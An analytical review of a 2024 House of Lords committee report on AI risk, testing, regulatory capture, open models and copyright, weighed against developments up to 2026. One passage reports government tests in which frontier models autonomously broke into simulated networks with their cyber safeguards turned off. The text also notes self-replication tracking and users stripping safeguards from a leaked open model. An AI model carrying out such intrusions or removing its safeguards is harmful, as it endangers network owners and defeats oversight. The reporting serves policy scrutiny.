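The committee used the yardstick's terms without saying that it was adopting the yardstick, and it probably did not mean these numbers. Taken literally, they contradict each other, because a risk with at least a 10% chance of happening within a decade cannot have only a 5% chance overall. The committee also cited surveys that put the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 10%, and the chance of such AI causing a global disaster by then would presumably be lower.

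In its summary, the committee called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated", a word that does not appear in its chapter on risk. If the committee thought there was a 10% chance of a global threat to human life within ten years, the word was wrong. Even a much smaller chance could matter. For comparison, the committee cited estimates that a nuclear war between superpowers would kill two to five billion people. A one-in-a-thousand chance of two billion deaths means two million expected deaths, which is 2,000 times the committee's threshold for a catastrophe.

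That calculation is weak because nobody has measured the probability, and multiplying a guess by billions of deaths can make almost any frightening story look urgent. "Exaggerated" would also be a fair description of the view that disaster was imminent or nearly certain, but the committee did not say whose estimates were too high, or by how much.

Stowell gave another reason for scepticism in the November 2024 debate. She said the committee had learned to ask where warnings of existential threat were coming from, because there was a "power struggle" over the technology within the industry. That was a good reason to check the warnings carefully, but a warning can be true even if the company issuing it has a selfish motive.

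### Warning indicators and compulsory tests

McLean confirmed that there were no agreed warning indicators for an AI catastrophe. Governments know fairly well which signs of a pandemic to look for. A comparable sign for AI might be a test result showing that a model could complete a serious cyberattack without help. The committee said there was "no cause for panic" but called the lack of agreed indicators an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how AI development could lead to catastrophe and what the warning signs would be.

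Engineers in older industries can do much more to anticipate failures than LLM developers can. John McDermid of the University of York said designers of aviation software plan for faults so that they can find them quickly. When a bug disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, engineers found it within 45 minutes. McDermid did not think this kind of analysis was yet possible for LLMs. Russell added that the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, which LLM developers could not do. He thought adding safeguards to a finished model did not work, and that developers would have to design safer systems from the start.

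OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed in 2023 to give the government early access to their models for safety research. The committee welcomed this but thought it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term. The people making such promises could be replaced suddenly, as when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Britain also had no testing agreements with Chinese companies, and it was unclear what ministers could do if any company released a dangerous model.

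The committee recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would share the results with the government, which would have powers to enforce safety recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to take it down.

Deciding which models to test would be difficult. Officials can measure a model's size or cost fairly easily, but a small model might be more dangerous than a large one. A model's capabilities are a better guide but harder to assess, and rules that covered too many models would burden small companies. McLean also said that no AI test yet came close to even the first stage of a medical trial. The committee was asking for compulsory tests before scientists had developed very good ones. The powers to suspend and recall models would still have been useful, since evidence of danger can come from sources other than tests.

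### What ministers did about testing

Donelan accepted part of the committee's advice on risk. DSIT was developing an AI Risk Register that covered immediate and catastrophic risks, and was making it consistent with the government's confidential assessment of national security risks. But she did not commit to warning indicators or to powers to recall models. She agreed that "some binding measures will ultimately be required", and said the government would not rush to legislate before it understood the risks.

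Labour ministers initially promised more. In the November 2024 debate, Vallance said that the government would impose binding requirements on the few companies developing the most advanced models and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. On mandatory testing, however, he called the voluntary arrangement "the correct one". He may have had other requirements in mind, but he did not reconcile the two positions. On existential risk, he said that experts disagreed and that officials would keep the question of "autonomous harm" under review.

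Testing was still voluntary in December 2026. Reynolds had rejected a legal duty to test, and the inspection powers proposed for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill were not yet law.

### The forecasts against the evidence of 2026

The committee's three-year period ends in February 2027. By early December 2026, no known AI-related event in Britain had reached the committee's threshold for a catastrophe.

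The report's judgement that LLMs would mainly help criminals do familiar things had also held up well. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point when he launched its annual report earlier in November. He thought the danger came from old vulnerabilities that people could now find and exploit on a huge scale, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

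The rating of "minor to moderate" is less well supported. The National Risk Register is designed to assess individual emergencies, and many moderate attacks could together cause much greater harm. *Cyber chief*, a November announcement from the National Cyber Security Centre, also warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Such attacks could cause the kind of failure the committee classed as catastrophic, although most of those two years fall after its forecast ends.

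AI systems have become much better at hacking. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network from start to finish. The attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also lists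 the test's limits: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-defended company. But the two models come much closer to the autonomous hacking tools that the committee had described as a possible route to catastrophe.

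The speed of progress surprised even the institute. It rates cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and tracks the length of the tasks that models can reliably complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

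These measurements are close to the warning indicators that the committee wanted. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also tracks whether models can copy themselves to other computers or carry out simplified AI research. Indicators are most useful when somebody has agreed in advance what to do if a model reaches them. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities includes being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. While testing Astra before its release, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level, and strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI set the threshold for itself, and British ministers still had no power to suspend a release.

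AI agents can now work through many steps over several hours, so they have gained at least part of the planning ability that Russell said was missing. Breaking into an undefended network is still much easier than overcoming determined human resistance, and it does not require a model to have harmful goals of its own. The committee's ten-year forecast on existential risk runs until 2034 and may yet prove right. But the committee made it when one of its main witnesses could point to long-term planning as a missing ability, and that reassurance is now much weaker.

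## The 2024 report on regulatory capture, open models and copyright

The Communications and Digital Committee feared that the companies building the most powerful models would shape the rules for AI, and called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve a few firms instead of the public, which can happen without bribery or lying. Some of the loudest warnings about catastrophic risk in 2023 had come from the same companies.

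### How capture happens

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee thought regulatory capture could begin with companies lobbying for rules that suit them. It could also begin with officials who know little about the technology and rely on the few people who understand it, many of whom work for the companies. If those advisers share an outlook, groupthink can set in, and nobody asks whether the advice is wrong. The committee cited Parliament's work on the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war in its discussion of groupthink.

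The result may be a rule that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Suppose every new model had to pass a safety test costing £2 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of pounds on a model would barely notice the cost, but a start-up might give up. The test would protect the large company from competition even if officials had introduced it in good faith and it made the public safer.

The committee's proposal for mandatory tests carried a risk of regulatory capture. The committee noted that large technology firms had led many of the calls for testing, and said that the tests must not impose "undue market barriers", particularly on providers of open models.

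Witnesses also wanted closer links with industry, including staff exchanges, because the public sector had few experts. In the United States, technology companies were reportedly paying the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy. The committee accepted that government needed outside expertise, but wanted stronger safeguards.

### Expertise inside the regulators

The 2023 White Paper relied on existing regulators to oversee AI, so the committee asked ten of them how many specialists they had. The regulators gave their numbers as full-time posts.

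| Regulator | Data scientists and similar staff | AI governance specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 82 | 1.5 |
| Financial Conduct Authority | More than 75 | No figure, but 3 staff in an AI lab |
| Ofcom (communications) | 60 | 0, though more than 20 staff did related work |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 12, plus 20 technologists | 0 |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 5 | 0 |
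| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 3 | 0 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 2 | 1.5 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | No figure | 9 |
| Ofqual (examinations) | No figure | 0 |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |

The regulators counted their staff in different ways, so the table is only a rough guide. A data scientist who analyses a regulator's own figures may never have examined a company's AI system, and several regulators said they lacked the expertise for technical audits. The equality commission was in the weakest position, with no specialists and too little money to pursue legal remedies, even though discrimination is one of the best-known problems with AI.

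Britain has about 90 regulators, and the White Paper had promised central teams in government to support them and coordinate their work. Eight months later, Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom was still unsure what "shape that will take". DSIT told the committee that the teams had 23 staff, with 10 assessing risk and 13 working on analysis, coordination and delivery.

The committee called this progress inadequate and wanted the main regulators to have standard powers to audit AI systems and demand information about them, backed by serious penalties. In her April 2024 response, Donelan offered £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools, but conceded that this would not fix everything. The money would come to about £110,000 each if shared equally among 90 regulators. She also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers.

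A shortage of experts makes capture easier but does not prove that it has happened. A regulator with no AI specialists might follow the companies' advice or do nothing.

### Testing the warnings about capture

Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, told the committee that "speculative claims of AI risk" must not turn large AI companies into a "government-protected cartel". The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, feared that dominant firms would distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture".

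Some of these critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would gain from lighter rules. Stability AI, a developer of open models, asked ministers to make competition "an explicit policy objective", and the committee recommended this in almost the same words. The advice may well have been good, but it shows how hard it is to find AI experts with nothing at stake. Lawrence's criticism is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since his Cambridge professorship is named after DeepMind.

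Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, rejected such criticism from Meta as "preposterous". The committee's report mentions his reply only in a news headline cited in a footnote, although he led one of the companies under suspicion.

The committee had good evidence that the conditions for capture existed, but very little that capture had occurred. The most convincing evidence would have been a rule that officials had changed to suit a large company without a good public reason, but Britain had not yet made any binding rules specifically for advanced models. The shift towards safety in 2023 might have reflected the companies' influence, or ministers might have found the warnings persuasive.

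Nearly three years later, Britain still has no such rules for large companies to use against their rivals. But ministers do depend on those companies, as Reynolds's fear of losing access to their models showed. The committee was right to worry about dependence. It expected dependence to lead to rules that kept out competitors, but so far it has been an argument for fewer rules.

### The taskforce chair's investments

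The committee's most detailed example was Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the government's AI taskforce since June 2023. He and his investment firm had put money into companies in the same field. DSIT announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safer, but it gave no deadline for confirming the sales.

Stowell asked for details in September. Munby (2023), then DSIT's most senior official, replied that she and Hogarth had reviewed his holdings and signed a statement of the measures they had agreed. She declined to publish it because it was "commercially sensitive".

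Members questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private, and were reassured that the government took the issue seriously. They praised Hogarth for accepting a public role at a financial cost to himself. The committee also said there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But it objected to the secrecy, and wanted the government to publish the types of measures agreed for senior AI roles and to confirm within six months of an appointment that they were complete.

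The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the details on 18 October 2024 in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Hogarth had sold his shares in the AI companies Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He had also sold his stake in another AI company, Faculty, although officials did not think it fell within the taskforce's scope. The sale prices were based on the shares' value when he took the job, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He still held shares in Stability AI but had arranged to make no personal profit from them.

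The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also limited Hogarth's continuing work as an investor. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest. He would also take no part in his firm's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope.

These strict terms support the committee's view that officials had taken the conflict seriously. They also weaken the case for secrecy, because the department later published much of what the committee had asked for. But it did so 16 months after the appointment and gave no dates for the sales.

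Four days before Hogarth's entry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had launched *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024), a collection of public registers for its appointees. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, a newsletter investigation, reported that the entry for Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the prime minister on AI, omitted his seat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a fund that invested in AI companies. Clifford had held the role while writing the government's AI action plan. The role did appear in the *Register of interests* (2024) of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that Clifford chaired.

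Anthropic appointed Clifford to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal (leaving particular decisions to other people).

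Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions, but it is harder to rely on when much of an organisation's work involves AI, as ARIA's does. Hogarth had at least sold his direct stake in Anthropic, whereas Clifford would work for the company while chairing a public body.

### Open and closed models

The industry was divided over open and closed models, and each side wanted rules that favoured its own products. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it requests. The developer of an open access model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that other people can download and change it. Developers may also release the code and training data, so openness is a matter of degree.

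Open models are usually cheaper for small firms to use and adapt, and outsiders can inspect them and suggest improvements. Lawrence compared them to the open-source software that had helped Google compete with Microsoft. Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that past neglect of competition had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The 2018 committee had worried about similar monopolies over data. Open models also seemed to suit Britain, where 60% of the roughly 3,170 AI companies were micro-businesses and only 4% were large.

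The main argument against open models is that a developer cannot correct or withdraw them once people have downloaded them, as it could with a closed model. Users can also remove the safeguards and pass on copies. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the online forum 4chan, users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded attempts to take it down. Adapting a model could also be very cheap, as researchers had trained one in six hours for a few hundred dollars.

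Google and Microsoft told the committee that they supported open technology in general but wanted more safeguards for powerful open models. Both companies had a commercial interest in closed models. Closed models are not entirely secure either, because hackers, spies or disgruntled employees may steal them.

The committee thought British businesses would benefit most from having both open and closed models, and that a market with only closed models would give a few companies too much power. It said banning highly capable open models would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective", and the Royal Academy of Engineering had pointed out that many models would be hosted overseas. The committee asked ministers not to stifle "low-risk" open models. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, and to review how far it was safe to publish the weights, code and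 data of some types of model.

This was a sensible compromise, but it requires someone to judge the risk before release. Officials can watch how people use a closed model and ask its developer to change it if problems appear, whereas they cannot correct an open model after its release. Camrose said he would strongly favour open models if they could be frozen at their current abilities, but he was worried about the next generation.

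The committee forecast that open models would multiply but were unlikely to outclass the best closed models within three years. In December 2026, two months before that period ends, the forecast looks right. The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading closed models from the United States. They are also capable enough for many businesses, as the committee expected.

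A gap of a few months is small for security purposes. Anyone may soon be able to download models with abilities that only a few companies control today, which leaves governments little time to prepare. British rules would also have limited influence over a model released in China.

### What the committee proposed and how ministers replied

To guard against capture, the committee wanted officials to be more willing to question advice, including advice from within government. It recommended that they:

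- make competition an explicit objective of AI policy, and keep the market under review with the Competition and Markets Authority;
- measure how new policies and standards would affect competition;
- use "red teaming", in which people deliberately argue against a proposal, along with criticism from outside government;
- improve their own technical knowledge;
- consult on proposed technical standards and benchmarks before adopting them.

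DSIT first told the media that it did "not accept" the committee's findings, but the formal response was friendlier. Donelan agreed that open models promoted competition and innovation, and said any future restrictions would aim to spare valuable open-source work. She pointed to a bill that would give the Competition and Markets Authority new powers over digital markets. To protect the integrity of its work, the government would require everyone joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit to declare conflicts of interest, which officials would manage.

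Declarations of interest can identify an official who might profit from a decision. They are much less useful when a whole team has come from the same few companies and shares their assumptions, or when a department cannot check what a company tells it.

In her letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) said the committee was disappointed that ministers had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards against regulatory capture. She said these safeguards needed to "go beyond declaring interests", and that even an unfounded impression that policymakers were too close to technology leaders could do lasting damage to public trust. She repeated the request for an explicit competition objective, and wanted people inside and outside government to test new policies against it.

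Donelan (2024) answered on 16 May that competition was already a core objective of the government's plan for digital regulation. She offered no new safeguards against capture, but said the government had brought in technical experts "without compromising our impartiality" and stressed that the AI Safety Institute was not a regulator and would not decide the rules.

Her point about expertise was good, because a government that can test a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. But she also wrote that the institute's team had experience from leading AI companies, and that its work would inform how the government regulated AI. That team could still influence policy through shared assumptions, even if every member had declared their investments and acted honestly.

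Parliament passed the competition bill later that month. It gave the Competition and Markets Authority more power to deal with dominant firms, but did not require AI officials to seek out criticism of their own proposals.

### Copyright

The committee's strongest criticism concerned copyright. It thought it unfair for technology companies to use other people's work commercially "without permission or compensation". OpenAI said it was impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. Microsoft argued that people have a right to read and learn from published works, and that developers should not need a licence to analyse works they had accessed legally. Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright scholar at Brunel University London, rejected the comparison with reading because developers had a commercial purpose.

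Donelan declined to take a view while cases were before the courts. Talks on a voluntary code had already failed. Stowell replied that ministers could promise to clarify the law without commenting on any case. She called their record "inadequate and deteriorating" and said their inaction amounted to endorsing the companies' practices.

The law is still unclear. The Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) lists an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the picture agency Getty Images was asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability AI liable for infringement, after losing on that point in the High Court in 2025.

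Ministers had favoured letting developers train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out, but in March 2026 they said this was no longer their preferred option. In August they responded to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data, by promising to look at best practice. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote in the letter *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026) that by October ministers had still not set out what regulation they intended. Her first question was which minister was now responsible for the subject.
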